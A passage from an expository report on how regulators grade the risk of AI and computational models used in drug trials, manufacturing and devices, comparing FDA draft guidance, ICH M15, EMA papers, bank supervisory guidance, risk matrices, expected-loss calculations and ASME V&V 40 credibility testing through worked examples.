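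This addresses the lack of a single measure well. In the example with 200 participants, a reviewer who reads the protocol will find the rule for conflicts and can reject a low rating, despite the 2%.

That answer is weaker for the vials. A reviewer could ask what defect rate the sample would reveal, but the draft doesn't call for this, and the FDA's example has a low rating even though it gives no sample size. A sponsor and a regulator can also agree on an inaccurate rating, because both may expect too much of a busy physician.

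The FDA's draft places the test of how the person and model perform together in the credibility plan, after the influence rating. A sponsor can therefore get a lower rating for having human reviewers before anyone has measured how many of the model's errors they catch. The draft does not tell sponsors to raise the rating if reviewers are later found to accept most of those errors. A sponsor could avoid this problem by testing the reviewers on cases with planted errors before proposing a rating, and bringing the share they caught to the first meeting with the FDA.

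## How much harm a wrong decision would do

Decision consequence, the other rating in model risk, is how serious the harm would be if the question of interest were answered wrongly. The FDA tells sponsors to rate it "irrespective of how modeling is used". For Drug A, the assessor asks how bad it would be if a participant who needed to stay in hospital had gone home, regardless of whether a neural network, a physician or a mix-up of files caused the mistake.

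The FDA assumes that a wrong decision has been made and ignores only how it came about. The rule is easy to misread as a question about what would happen without the model. On that reading, the consequence in the Drug A trial would be nil, because every participant would stay in hospital and nobody could go home by mistake.

### Why the model stays out of the rating

The earlier formula for a wrong decision through the model needs one more term to become an estimate of harm:

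expected harm through the model = chance that the model makes the error × chance that nothing else catches it × harm if the wrong decision stands

Influence corresponds roughly to the middle term, and consequence to the last. A physician who examines each Drug A participant and can overrule the model lowers the middle term and therefore the influence rating. If the sponsor also rated the consequence as medium because the physician would probably notice a mistake, the same examination would lower the grade twice. The consequence rating should reflect the harm done once a participant has wrongly gone home, when the physician has already failed to notice the mistake.

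The consequence rating does not include the model's expected accuracy. If it did, a sponsor who expected the model to be right 99% of the time might rate the consequence as low because errors would be rare. The model would then need less testing, even though testing is the only way to check the 99% figure.

A small change of wording can break the rule. CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, asks in its *Stage 3* for the decision consequence "if the model were incorrect". For Drug A, an incorrect model means a wrong decision, because nothing else informs the decision. For Drug B, the release test can detect a fault that the camera misses, so a camera error does less harm on average than releasing a bad batch. An assessor who follows CMAC's wording could therefore give a lower consequence rating because of the release test.

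Assessors can also let the severity of harm affect the influence rating. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate an AI system that books clinic appointments as having medium influence because it makes no safety-critical decisions. But the system works largely on its own, which suggests high influence under the FDA's definition. They also rate the consequence as low because a wrong booking rarely harms anyone, so the mildness of the harm lowers both ratings.

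### Severity and probability

In the webinar on the FDA's 2023 device guidance, Pathmanathan said that minor inconvenience to a patient might justify a low rating for decision consequence, and serious injury or death a high one. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider both the severity and probability of a harm because decision consequence is, in his words, "essentially risk" as defined in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

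"Probability" could mean the chance that the model errs, the chance that the final decision is wrong, or the chance that a wrong decision leads to harm. Only the third can be judged without considering the model, because the other two depend on the model and the evidence used alongside it. The EMA explicitly asks for the third under M15. The FDA's AI draft refers to the probability that the adverse outcome would occur, which an assessor could read in any of the three ways.

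Suppose that 1 in 5 of the Drug A participants who need monitoring will have the reaction, and that it kills 1 in 10 people who have it at home but 1 in 100 who have it in hospital. Wrongly sending one of these participants home then raises their chance of dying by 1.8 percentage points, from 0.2% to 2%. A sponsor could estimate these figures from earlier trials and medical records before anyone tests the model.

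The FDA gives no such estimate for either of its examples. It rates the consequence as high in both, so sponsors have no example of a medium or low consequence in the draft.

### Detectability

Detectability is the chance of noticing an error before it does harm. Manufacturers use it in failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a process can fail. They commonly score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores.

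An assessor could count the release test for Drug B in both ratings. In the earlier example, measuring 50 vials misses a 1% rate of underfilling 61% of the time. The low influence rating already accounts for this test. If the assessor also lowers the consequence rating because the test might find the short vials before a patient receives one, they count the test twice. That treats it as two separate samples, which would both miss the problem about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61), instead of one sample that misses it 61% of the time.

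The EMA's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and notes that some tools also include detectability. It states that detection controls matter even in methods that don't score detectability separately, because they can reduce the probability of harm. Detectability can therefore still affect the rating through a lower probability, even if it is removed from the list of parts. This causes less trouble in ordinary drug quality work, where a manufacturer can make one estimate for the whole process and has no separate influence rating.

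In a footnote to its AI draft, the FDA repeats the Q9(R1) sentence about detectability almost word for word, but it doesn't say whether sponsors should use detectability or how to avoid counting a check twice. The FDA refers sponsors to the 2023 device guidance for more information, but its slides on that guidance list only probability and severity. Kandikatla and Radeljić go further than the FDA and make detectability a full part of decision consequence, which can lead to the error in the Drug B calculation.

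A check made before the decision, such as the release test, helps to answer the question, so it belongs in the influence rating. A check made afterwards can limit the harm from a wrong answer, so it can lower the consequence rating. For example, a nurse might notice that a vial is underfilled and fetch another. In the Drug A trial, staff could phone every participant six hours after discharge and keep an ambulance ready. That would help someone who had wrongly been sent home, whoever made the decision, but only if the reaction usually starts late enough for the call to matter.

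### Refusals, delays and needless monitoring

If a model that replaces a trial's control group is wrong, it can make a useless drug look effective, and patients may then take that drug instead of a better one. An error can also make a good drug look useless, and patients may never get it. Other errors could cause a company to run an unnecessary second trial, or a participant to spend a day in hospital without reason.

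The FDA's definition refers to any adverse outcome, which is broad enough to include all of these. But in its two examples, the FDA discusses only participants who go home when they should stay and vials that pass when they should fail. Under M15, the EMA mentions patient safety and lack of efficacy as examples of negative effects, and neither mentions nor excludes refusal or delay. Needless monitoring would fit at the low end of Pathmanathan's scale, which starts with inconvenience.

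Q9(R1) is the most explicit about harm from going without a medicine. The EMA defines harm there as damage to health, including damage from a "loss of product quality or availability", and identifies manufacturing problems as a significant cause of shortages. Suppose the Drug B camera wrongly rejects 2% of a batch of 100,000 ten-dose vials, so the manufacturer discards 20,000 good doses. If other companies sell the same drug, the loss is mostly financial and isn't harm under this definition. If Drug B is the only supply, some patients may miss treatment. In their bank example, Kandikatla and Radeljić also count the bank's own financial losses and damage to its reputation as harm.

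The case for counting harm from refusal and delay is that a patient who dies for lack of a drug is harmed as much as one who dies from a side effect. If a drug would prevent 10 deaths a month, and a model's error leads the company to run an unnecessary 18-month trial, 180 people die whom the drug would have saved.

Such losses are also easy to overlook. Patients can report a side effect, but nobody can identify a patient whom an unapproved drug would have saved. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes a similar gap in drug discovery, where safety models learn from compounds that companies chose to test. Chemists have little or no outcome data on the compounds they set aside over safety concerns, and excluding those compounds doesn't prove they were unsafe.

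Suppose chemists considered 1,000 compounds, excluded 300 under a safety rule and tested the other 700, of which 70 were toxic. The excluded compounds could all have been safe or all toxic, so the toxicity rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. Dunn and Beltran point out that if the rule prevented every measurement on such compounds, reweighting the existing data cannot recover the missing results. An assessor who counts only documented harms will therefore tend to underestimate the harm from wrongful refusals.

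One argument against counting lost benefits is that the drug's benefit is still unproven when the sponsor rates the model. If the drug in the example has only a 1 in 5 chance of working, the expected loss from the delay is 36 lives, not 180. A regulator can also reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives, although that comes too late for patients who die in the meantime. A practical objection is that if every lost benefit counted in full, almost any question about a drug for a fatal disease would have a high consequence, and the rating would no longer help regulators decide which models need the most testing.

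These are reasons to rate refusals carefully, but not to leave them out. A high rating makes sense when there is already good evidence that the drug works and patients have no alternative. A low one is easier to defend when similar drugs are on sale. The sponsor could rate each kind of wrong answer separately and use the highest rating for the grade. Descriptions of the other wrong answers would still help in setting the model's performance threshold, since a stricter rule for sending people home keeps more of them in hospital needlessly.

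Counting wrongful refusals as a harm doesn't give sponsors a reason to test a model less. If the worst outcome determines the rating, adding another kind of harm can only raise the rating or leave it unchanged, and a higher rating calls for more testing. Testing can itself delay a useful drug, but that delay occurs even when the answer is right, so it is relevant to how much evidence to require rather than to decision consequence.

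### Small harms to many people, grave harm to a few

Severity and probability can both describe what happens to one person, and neither the FDA's draft nor M15 tells sponsors how to account for the number of people exposed. Counting them can change which of two wrong decisions is rated more harmful. Suppose 5 participants in the Drug A trial wrongly go home, each with an added 1.8% chance of dying. The expected number of added deaths is about 0.1. Now suppose a factory model passes blood-thinning tablets that are slightly too weak. The shortfall makes no difference to nearly all of the 2 million people who take them, but 1 in 50,000 has a stroke as a result, for a total of 40 strokes.

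The Drug A mistake is about 900 times more likely to cause a catastrophe for each person affected, but the weak tablets cause more than 400 times as many catastrophes in total. An assessor who thinks only about the typical patient would call the tablet error minor and miss the strokes. Many errors that seem minor do serious harm in a large population, because it includes frail people for whom even a slight error is serious.

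Some harms stay small for everyone. It is unclear whether a million people each having a day of mild nausea is worse than one death, and Q9(R1) doesn't settle the question. The EMA explains in Q9(R1) that a quantitative estimate works for one consequence at a time, and that some tools use a relative score to combine several levels of severity. Such a score depends on how many days of nausea count as much as one death, which medical data can't determine. If the number is 100,000, the nausea is ten times worse than the death, and if it is 10 million, the death is ten times worse.

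Rating a wrong decision by the worst harm any one person could plausibly suffer avoids having to decide how many minor harms equal a severe one, and it prevents minor harms to many people from outweighing a severe harm to one. But it rates a danger the same whether it threatens 5 people or 2 million. A sponsor can correct for this in the written justification by stating the number of people exposed, the severity of the harm and each person's chance of suffering it.

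## Combining influence and consequence into a grade of model risk

After rating influence and consequence separately, the sponsor combines them into one grade of model risk. The FDA illustrates this step with a risk matrix, a grid with influence on one axis, consequence on the other, and model risk in the cells. Model risk rises from low to high as either rating increases. Drug A's model is in the high-risk corner, while Drug B's camera gets a medium grade because its influence is low. The FDA explains its grade for only these two combinations and gives no formula for the others.

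### How the rule for combining changes the grade

Many organisations rate both influence and consequence from 1 to 5, which makes a grid of 25 cells. Some multiply the two numbers to get a grade, some add them, and others take the higher one. The scores and cut-offs in this table are invented.

| Rule | Drug A (5 and 5) | Drug B (1 and 5) | A middling model (3 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply: low up to 5, high from 15 | 25, high | 5, low | 9, medium |
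| Add: low up to 4, high from 8 | 10, high | 6, medium | 6, medium |
| Take the higher: low up to 2, high from 4 | 5, high | 5, high | 3, medium |

Drug B's camera could get any of the three grades, even though neither of its ratings has changed. This is because the scores are ranks, which give an order but not the distances between levels. A consequence score of 5 might mean a death and a 4 a week in hospital, while a 2 and a 1 might mean two kinds of headache. Multiplying or adding the scores treats each step as if its size were known. Using more levels doesn't solve this, and assessors may not be able to defend the finer distinctions it requires.

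The single grade also doesn't show whether influence or consequence raised it. Suppose a model decides, with no other check, which trial participants get a text message reminding them of an appointment. Its influence is high and its consequence is low, so an assessor might well grade it as medium, like Drug B's camera. The sponsor mostly needs to know how often the reminder model is wrong, but for the camera it also needs to know whether the sample measurements would reveal a rare but dangerous fault. A reviewer who sees only "medium" can't tell these cases apart, so assessors should report both ratings with the grade.

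### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He compared their grades with expected loss, the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, and found that a matrix can grade a smaller risk above a larger one.

To see how this could happen with AI models, suppose an assessor measures influence as the chance that a model's error goes undetected despite all the other evidence. The assessor rates influence as high at 10% or more and consequence as high at 100 units of harm or more. A model with two high ratings gets a high grade, and a model with one gets a medium grade.

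- A dosing model's errors reach the decision 9% of the time and then cost 1,000 units. The expected loss per error is 0.09 × 1,000 = 90, and the grade is medium.
- A packaging model's errors reach the decision 11% of the time and then cost 110 units. The expected loss per error is 0.11 × 110 = 12.1, and the grade is high.

The packaging model would therefore get more testing, although an error by the dosing model does over seven times as much harm on average. The grid only accounts for whether a model is above or below each cut-off, so the packaging model, which is barely above both, gets a higher grade than the dosing model, which is just below one and exceeds the other by a factor of ten.

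Very different risks can also share a grade. If 90% of a third model's errors got through and each of those caused a loss of 100,000 units, the expected loss would be 90,000 units per error, yet the model would get the same high grade as the packaging model. Cox concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

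He wrote that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe harms are also the less likely ones. The dosing and packaging models are such a pair. An assessor who followed the grades would pick the wrong model as the more dangerous one every time, which is worse than the half they would get wrong by tossing a coin. Such pairs are likely to be common in drug regulation, because sponsors have good reason to add the most checks where an error would do the most harm. High consequence will then often come with low influence, as it does for Drug B.

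Cox also objected that the ratings depend on judgement, so two people can place the same risk in different cells. The FDA's matrix is more exposed to this problem than the invented example because it has no numerical cut-offs.

### What a matrix can still do

The errors in this example all involve the medium grade. Every model graded high has an expected loss of at least 10 units per error (10% of 100), and every model graded low has an expected loss below 10, so the grid never grades a smaller risk high and a larger one low. Cox made this a minimum requirement for any matrix and worked out which arrangements of cells can meet it. A well-designed grid can therefore serve a regulator who mainly wants to separate the models that need very thorough testing from those that need little.

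One practical argument for the FDA's approach is that a sponsor can rate influence and consequence before testing the model. Calculating the expected loss from using the model requires its error rate, which the sponsor has not yet measured when it grades the model's risk. The sponsor could calculate the loss for a range of plausible error rates, but someone would still have to choose the range.

A coarse grade may also be enough, because the sponsor uses it to open a discussion with the FDA about how much testing to do. A toxicologist, a statistician and a factory engineer can debate whether a harm is "medium" without first agreeing on a dollar value for it.

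These arguments are convincing for clear cases such as Drug A, but less so for Drug B, which is in the middle of the grid, where the grades are least reliable. The FDA's matrix also has no cut-offs between the levels, so nobody can check whether it meets Cox's minimum requirement.

### Calculating the expected loss

Engineers who have test results can replace the grade with a calculation. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define model risk as the expected impact of using a model:

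model risk = sum over all true states and outputs of (chance of the state × chance of the output in that state × cost of the result)

The calculation subtracts benefits from harms, so it can compare a model with current practice, which also has risks. The FDA's grade doesn't make that comparison, so it can't show whether refusing the model would be safer. A model that misses fewer dangerous cases than the physicians it replaces could still be high-risk under the draft, which is appropriate if the grade is used to decide how thoroughly to test the model.

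In the earlier Drug A example, 50 participants will have the reaction and the model wrongly places 5 of them in the low-risk group. If, as before, the reaction kills 1 in 10 people at home and 1 in 100 in hospital, sending those 5 home adds 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 expected deaths. If physicians catch 3 of the errors, the figure falls to 0.18. A matrix might show the physicians' contribution as a drop from high to medium risk, or not show it at all.

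A decision diagram helps set up such a calculation. It has circles for uncertain facts, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for losses, with arrows between them. For Drug A, one arrow would run from the circle for the model's output to the rectangle for the discharge decision, and another from there to the diamond for harm. A second circle, for whether the participant will have the reaction, would also have an arrow to the diamond for harm. An output with no arrow to any decision carries no risk beyond the cost of producing it.

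Di Francesco and colleagues tested their method on a neural network used to detect defects in X-ray images of welds. They compared three options: an inspector examines every image, the model is used alone, or the inspector examines only the images the model flags for cracking or lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach all the way through the joint). For each option, they calculated the expected cost per image, including repairs and later failures.

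| True state of the weld | Inspector examines all | Model alone | Inspector examines serious reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The model saves money on sound welds and loses it on defective ones, because a missed defect can lead to a leak or a rupture. Adding the inspector doesn't prevent the worst errors, since nobody examines a cracked weld that the model calls sound. The best choice depends on what share of the welds are defective. If the three defects are equally common, using the model and inspector together is cheaper than using the inspector alone when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. For 1,000 welds of which 900 are sound, using both costs about £391,000 and the inspector alone costs £500,000. If only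 800 are sound, using both costs £738,000 and the inspector alone costs £650,000. A matrix would give the model the same grade in both projects, because its influence and the harm from a missed crack are the same.

The method allows for the uncertainty left by a small test set. The model correctly classified all 60 test images showing lack of penetration, yet the inspector was still the cheaper choice. Sixty successes can't rule out a small miss rate, so the calculation used a rate of about 1.6%. With failures costing nearly £100,000 on average in this example, even that rate made relying on the model more expensive than paying the inspector.

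The calculation also has weaknesses. The researchers assumed that the inspector makes no mistakes, which favours manual work, and they had to put a price on every failure. A sponsor would have to put a price on a death or a stroke, and a precise total can make the chosen price look like a measured one. Precise calculations also misled banks. Di Francesco and colleagues quote the official British review of the 2008 financial crisis, which concluded that mathematical sophistication had provided false assurance instead of containing risk.

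### As low as reasonably practicable

Deciding whether a risk is small enough requires a standard as well as an expected loss. British safety regulators use the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company has to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would take effort out of proportion to the benefit.

In the Drug A example, two participants who will have the reaction still go home after the physicians' review. Suppose a blood test six hours after the dose would catch one of them and reduce the expected deaths from 0.18 to 0.09. Under ALARP, the sponsor would have to add the test unless its cost and inconvenience were out of proportion to that gain. The model's grade might be the same with or without the test, in which case a sponsor using only the matrix would have no reason to add it.

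Di Francesco and colleagues also apply the principle to testing. More test results are worth paying for only if they could change the decision. For 100 images showing lack of penetration, they calculated that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because it would not change which way of working is cheapest. They treat the model risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. English courts have traditionally been stricter, allowing a company to reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

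### Drug A under other rules

The ICH guideline on modelling, M15, is the document most similar to the FDA's draft. RAPS, the regulatory affairs society, reported that M15's final text keeps the framework of the 2024 consultation version. Under M15, the EMA expects a low grade when influence and consequence are both low and a high grade when both are high, so Drug A's model is high-risk here too. When the ratings differ, the grade "may be driven by the most influential of the two", and the sponsor has to explain why.

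Sponsors could grade the same model's risk differently. Suppose a physician examines every Drug A participant and can overrule the model, which gives the model low influence on a decision with high consequence. One sponsor could argue that the risk is high because the danger to participants should determine the grade, while another could argue that it is low because the model barely affects the decision. The FDA graded the same combination as medium for Drug B. Since the FDA has also adopted M15, a sponsor whose model falls under both documents could find support for different grades in FDA guidance.

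M15 separately rates model impact, which is how far a proposal departs from what regulators normally expect. Drug A's rating would probably be high, because earlier trials kept everyone in hospital. The rating gives regulators early notice of an unusual proposal, even when its model risk is low.

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) instead uses two labels: "high patient risk" for systems that affect patient safety, and "high regulatory impact" for those with a substantial effect on regulators' decisions. The draft used "high risk", but the agency changed the wording after the EU's AI Act gave that phrase a legal meaning, according to RAPS.

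Drug A's model would count as high patient risk, but its regulatory impact is less clear. The model doesn't measure whether the drug works, but reactions at home might go unrecorded and make the drug look safer than it is. By contrast, a model that replaces the control group in a late-stage trial may pose little direct danger to participants, but an error could lead to the approval of a drug that doesn't work. Both models could be rated high risk under the FDA's matrix, while the European labels separate risk to patients from impact on the regulatory decision.

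The EMA applies its two labels separately rather than combining them into a grade. In a clinical trial, either label is enough for the agency to expect access to the full model and its training data, unless the agency has already approved the method for that use. A low rating on one label therefore can't offset a high rating on the other. The drawback is that the EMA's paper has no scale for cases in between and does not define "substantial".

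In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA published joint principles, one of which calls for validation, risk mitigation and oversight proportionate to the context of use and the "determined model risk". That principle doesn't specify how to determine the risk, so the agencies' different schemes remain in place.

### How bank supervisors grade models

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses, and their supervisors had rules on model risk long before drug regulators did. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has banks judge a model's materiality by its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose matters because a model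 that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the 2011 guidance already called materiality an important consideration, but the new text gives it more emphasis.

The bank then considers inherent risk, which comes from the model's assumptions, complexity and data. Drug regulators deliberately leave this out of the grade. The FDA states that model risk is "not risk intrinsic to the model", and M15 has a similar warning. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A could use either a scorecard with three blood values or a neural network with 400 inputs. The FDA's grade would be the same for both, because the same people would be sent home based on the model's output alone. A bank supervisor's method would give the neural network a higher risk grade.

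The FDA's choice keeps the grade about the decision, and its reviewers can address complexity when they agree on the tests. The advantage of the bank method is that a complicated model gets attention from the start. The EMA's reflection paper is closer to the bank method, since it lists the technology and data quality among the factors that affect risk.

The Federal Reserve also asks banks to assess risk across all their models together. If the sponsor of Drug A used the same hospital's records to train both the discharge model and a model that sets doses, an error in those records could affect both. Participants might get too high a dose and then go home too early. Assessors who looked at each model separately could miss this, because they would assume the other model was working normally.

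The bank rules are also narrower in that they define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The hardship of a borrower wrongly refused a loan therefore counts only if it also costs the bank money. If the definition were applied literally to Drug A, a participant's death would count only to the extent that it cost the sponsor money.

| Rules | Drug A's model | What they count that others leave out or treat less fully |
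|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | High risk | The other evidence on the question, in factories as well as trials |
| M15 (EMA version) | High risk, probably high impact | Departure from what regulators expect |
| EMA reflection paper | High patient risk, regulatory impact unclear | Whether the harm reaches patients directly or through a regulator's decision |
| Federal Reserve guidance, by analogy | Material because of its purpose | Scale, complexity and shared weaknesses across models |

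The American bank guidance has become less demanding. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, clarified that smaller community banks did not have to validate their models every year. Under the 2026 text, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, though OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agency would request information on how banks use them. So if Drug A's model were a language model that read patients' records, the bank guidance would offer no ready-made grade.

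### When a strength should not offset a weakness

A low influence rating can legitimately offset a high consequence rating, because a model's error does harm only if it affects the decision. But the offset is justified only if the influence rating is sound, and the low rating for Drug B's camera is hard to defend for rare faults.

Evidence about the model itself doesn't work this way. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that assessors should not hide a serious weakness on one dimension by averaging it with strong evidence on another into a single risk score. They want assessors to ask separately whether an output means what its users think it means, whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, and whether the result holds for the people and place where the model will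 be used.

Suppose an assessor scores Drug A's model 5 out of 5 on the first two questions and 1 on the third, because nobody has tested it on participants with kidney disease. Averaging the scores gives a respectable 3.7, even though the model's accuracy in other participants does not protect those with kidney disease.

Aycock, Battisti and colleagues (2024), in *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, reach a similar conclusion about simulated trials, which link models of the device, the patient and the physician's choices. One inaccurate component can undermine the whole trial, so they recommend collecting evidence on each component before testing the complete system. Dunn and Beltran apply the same logic to drug discovery. When a company drops an old safety rule, a new laboratory test may replace the rule's protection, but it doesn't necessarily supply the missing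 results on compounds the rule had kept out of testing. They therefore check for lost protection and missing results separately.

If any weakness were enough to block a model, few would pass. Mukundan and colleagues avoid this by matching the response to the problem:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution has to reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too thin, the institution can collect more, narrow the use or hold off.
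- If the evidence supports a limited use, the regulator permits only that use, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution stops relying on it and reconsiders past decisions.

The model for Drug A has not been tested on participants with kidney disease, so the sponsor would need to gather more evidence or narrow the model's role. The sponsor could use the model to send home only participants like those in the tests, and keep everyone with kidney disease in hospital until it has test results for them.

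## How the risk grade sets the amount of evidence

In step 4, the sponsor uses the risk grade to plan how to test the model. ASME's V&V 40 has a more explicit procedure for this than the FDA's draft.

### Credibility factors and gradations

Users of V&V 40 separately plan and judge each aspect of the testing, called a credibility factor. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists 13 factors, while Park and Lee (2026) evaluated 23 in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*. Both counts are correct because four of the 13 factors have several parts, which can be counted separately.

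| Group | Factors, with the number of parts in brackets | Factors | Counting parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Software quality; code verification; error from the mesh; error from the equation solver; mistakes by the user | 5 | 5 |
| Validation | Simplifying assumptions; model inputs (2); test samples (4); test conditions (4); match between the model's inputs and the experiment's; comparison of outputs (4) | 6 | 16 |
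| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities measured; relevance of the validation to the context of use | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 23 |

Each factor or part has a gradation, a ranked list of two to four levels of rigour. In its January 2024 webinar for device makers, the FDA showed the full gradation for the number of test samples:

- Level a: the manufacturer tests a single sample.
- Level b: it tests several samples, but too few to be statistically relevant.
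- Level c: it tests a statistically relevant number.

The user chooses a target level for each factor based on the risk grade, runs the tests and compares the level achieved with the target. For a low-risk model, one sample might be enough. Most levels describe how thorough the work was, not how well the model performed. A manufacturer could reach level c for the number of samples and still find that the model predicts badly. Agreement between the model and the experiment is a separate part of the output comparison.

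No rule converts a risk grade into a level for each factor, and a medium grade has no obvious equivalent when a factor has only two levels. Park and Lee placed the levels of every factor on a common 12-step scale. Under the FDA's 2023 device guidance, manufacturers define the gradations for their planned evidence, and the agency recommends the V&V 40 factors for bench tests. Before testing, manufacturers explain why the evidence would be sufficient if the results came out as expected. If they then miss a target, they can still argue that the model is adequate.

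### One simulation in two roles

Park and Lee applied the standard to a titanium plate that surgeons use to hold a broken rib together. Their simulation predicts how the plate bends in a standard bench test, in which two rollers support it and two others press on it. They assessed the simulation for two contexts of use and rated the consequence of a wrong decision as medium in both, because a plate that fails could injure the patient or require another operation.

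| | Stand-alone evidence | Supplement to bench tests |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does adding screw holes weaken the plate in the bending test? | Can the model predict how pre-bent plates perform? |
| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Target levels | Chosen for this use | The same |
| Permitted error | Below 5%, with uncertainty taken into account | Below 10% |
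| Error against bench tests | Up to 4.7%, on the existing 8-hole plate only | Up to 7%, on the pre-bent plates themselves |
| Prediction | Performance changes by less than 0.2% with 10 or 12 holes | Errors small enough for a supporting role |

The researchers used the same target levels for both roles because the levels are cumulative, so work that meets a higher level also meets the lower ones. The study therefore doesn't show how much less testing a sponsor could do at the lower grade. Park and Lee suggest that for the supporting role alone, they could have aimed lower on several uncertainty factors, since a medium grade requires only a simple percentage difference.

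The grade changed the permitted error, which affected the outcome. For plates mounted with the curve facing one way, the model predicted that permanent bending would start at a force of 108.95 newtons, and the average in the bench tests was 101.85 newtons. This 7% error passes at the 10% threshold but would have failed at 5%.

For the stand-alone role, Park and Lee also checked whether the error was small compared with the uncertainty:

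- error = simulated value − measured value
- combined uncertainty = √(input uncertainty² + measurement uncertainty²)
- permitted range = 1.73 × combined uncertainty

The simulated stiffness of the 8-hole plate was 58.90 newtons per millimetre and the measured stiffness was 57.65, an error of 1.25. The input uncertainty was 1.04 and the measurement uncertainty 0.19, which gives a combined uncertainty of 1.06 and a permitted range of 1.83, so the stiffness prediction passed. The prediction of the force needed to bend the plate by 10 millimetres failed because its error was more than twice the permitted range. The researchers accepted the model anyway because the error was below 5%. They attributed the mismatch to a simplified description of how titanium behaves once it bends permanently.

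Poor measurements weaken this check by widening the permitted range, which makes it easier to pass. The check also depends on estimating the uncertainty correctly. Bending strength is the force at which permanent bending starts multiplied by a fixed 8 millimetres, so both should pass or both should fail. However, the force passed and the strength failed. Park and Lee used a measurement uncertainty of 4.5 for the strength, whereas multiplying the uncertainty for the force by 8 gives 12.3. With that value, the strength would have passed too.

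A more serious problem is that Park and Lee lowered some target levels to fit the evidence they had. They wrote that for the stand-alone role they aimed for at least the second level on three-level factors and the third on four-level factors. Yet they set the lowest level for both the number and the range of test conditions, because they had tested only one condition. They had also bent only five flat plates, one of which they excluded because it slipped. They explain that they moderated these goals "in proportion to the available evidence". But a target should show whether the evidence is sufficient for the risk, and researchers who lower it to match their evidence will always meet it.

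Nobody bent a real 10-hole or 12-hole plate. The prediction is plausible because the rollers stay the same distance apart and the extra length lies outside them, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of how a longer plate would behave in a patient's chest. Park and Lee conclude that physical tests would be necessary before the simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence, so by their own account the work at the higher grade didn't justify the use for which they had set that grade.

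### Evidence that suffices only for lower risk

An assessment can also establish the highest risk for which the existing evidence is enough. Dreyer, Hosseini Nasab and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep*, simulated how the plastic insert of an artificial knee wears down. A laboratory test of five million steps takes about four months, and their simulation took about four days. In their hypothetical context of use, a manufacturer would run the simulation to find which version of a new implant wears fastest, then test that version physically.

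The physical test limits the model's influence, but it can't correct every error. If the simulation picks the wrong version to test, the one that wears fastest goes untested.

The researchers compared the simulation with physical tests of three implants under each of two walking patterns. Given the forces from the standard test, the simulation predicted 4.8 cubic millimetres of wear per million steps, while the real implants lost 1.3 to 1.9. The simulated knee's movements had differed from the real one's by a few millimetres or degrees. Given the movements recorded on the machine, the simulation predicted 1.6, within the measured range. It also predicted 3.5 for a walking pattern measured in patients, for which the real implants lost 3.5 to 4.9.

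Dreyer and colleagues concluded that the model was credible for low-to-medium risk, and only when the user supplies the knee's movements as input. The limit on inputs matters as much as the risk grade, because a manufacturer that supplied forces instead could overestimate wear threefold. The evidence also came from one implant design in one combination of sizes, but the context of use involves comparing versions of a new design.

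Other teams have matched evidence to risk differently. Santiago, Butakoff and colleagues (2022), in *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, modelled blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump. They rated influence as low and consequence as high, the same ratings as for Drug B's camera, and set medium credibility goals. They still compared the model with six experiments, including extreme pump settings, and used over 100 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year).

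Scuoppo, Catalano and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta*, chose the highest of five levels for a model of a bulging aorta. They tested it on six patients, and the error was below their 5% limit in most cases. V&V 40 therefore gives researchers common terms for describing rigour, but it doesn't set a fixed amount of evidence for each grade.

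### What the FDA wants in a plan for an AI model

In its AI draft, the FDA lists what the sponsor should describe in a credibility assessment plan. It does not adopt V&V 40's credibility factors or their gradations. The last column gives examples for Drug A.

| Part of the plan | What the sponsor describes | Example for Drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs and outputs; the type of model and its internal structure; how the developers chose the inputs; why they chose this approach | Which blood values the model uses, and why a simple scorecard would not do |
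| Development data | Sources, processing and labelling; the split between training and tuning; why the data are relevant and reliable | Who decided that a past participant had had the reaction |
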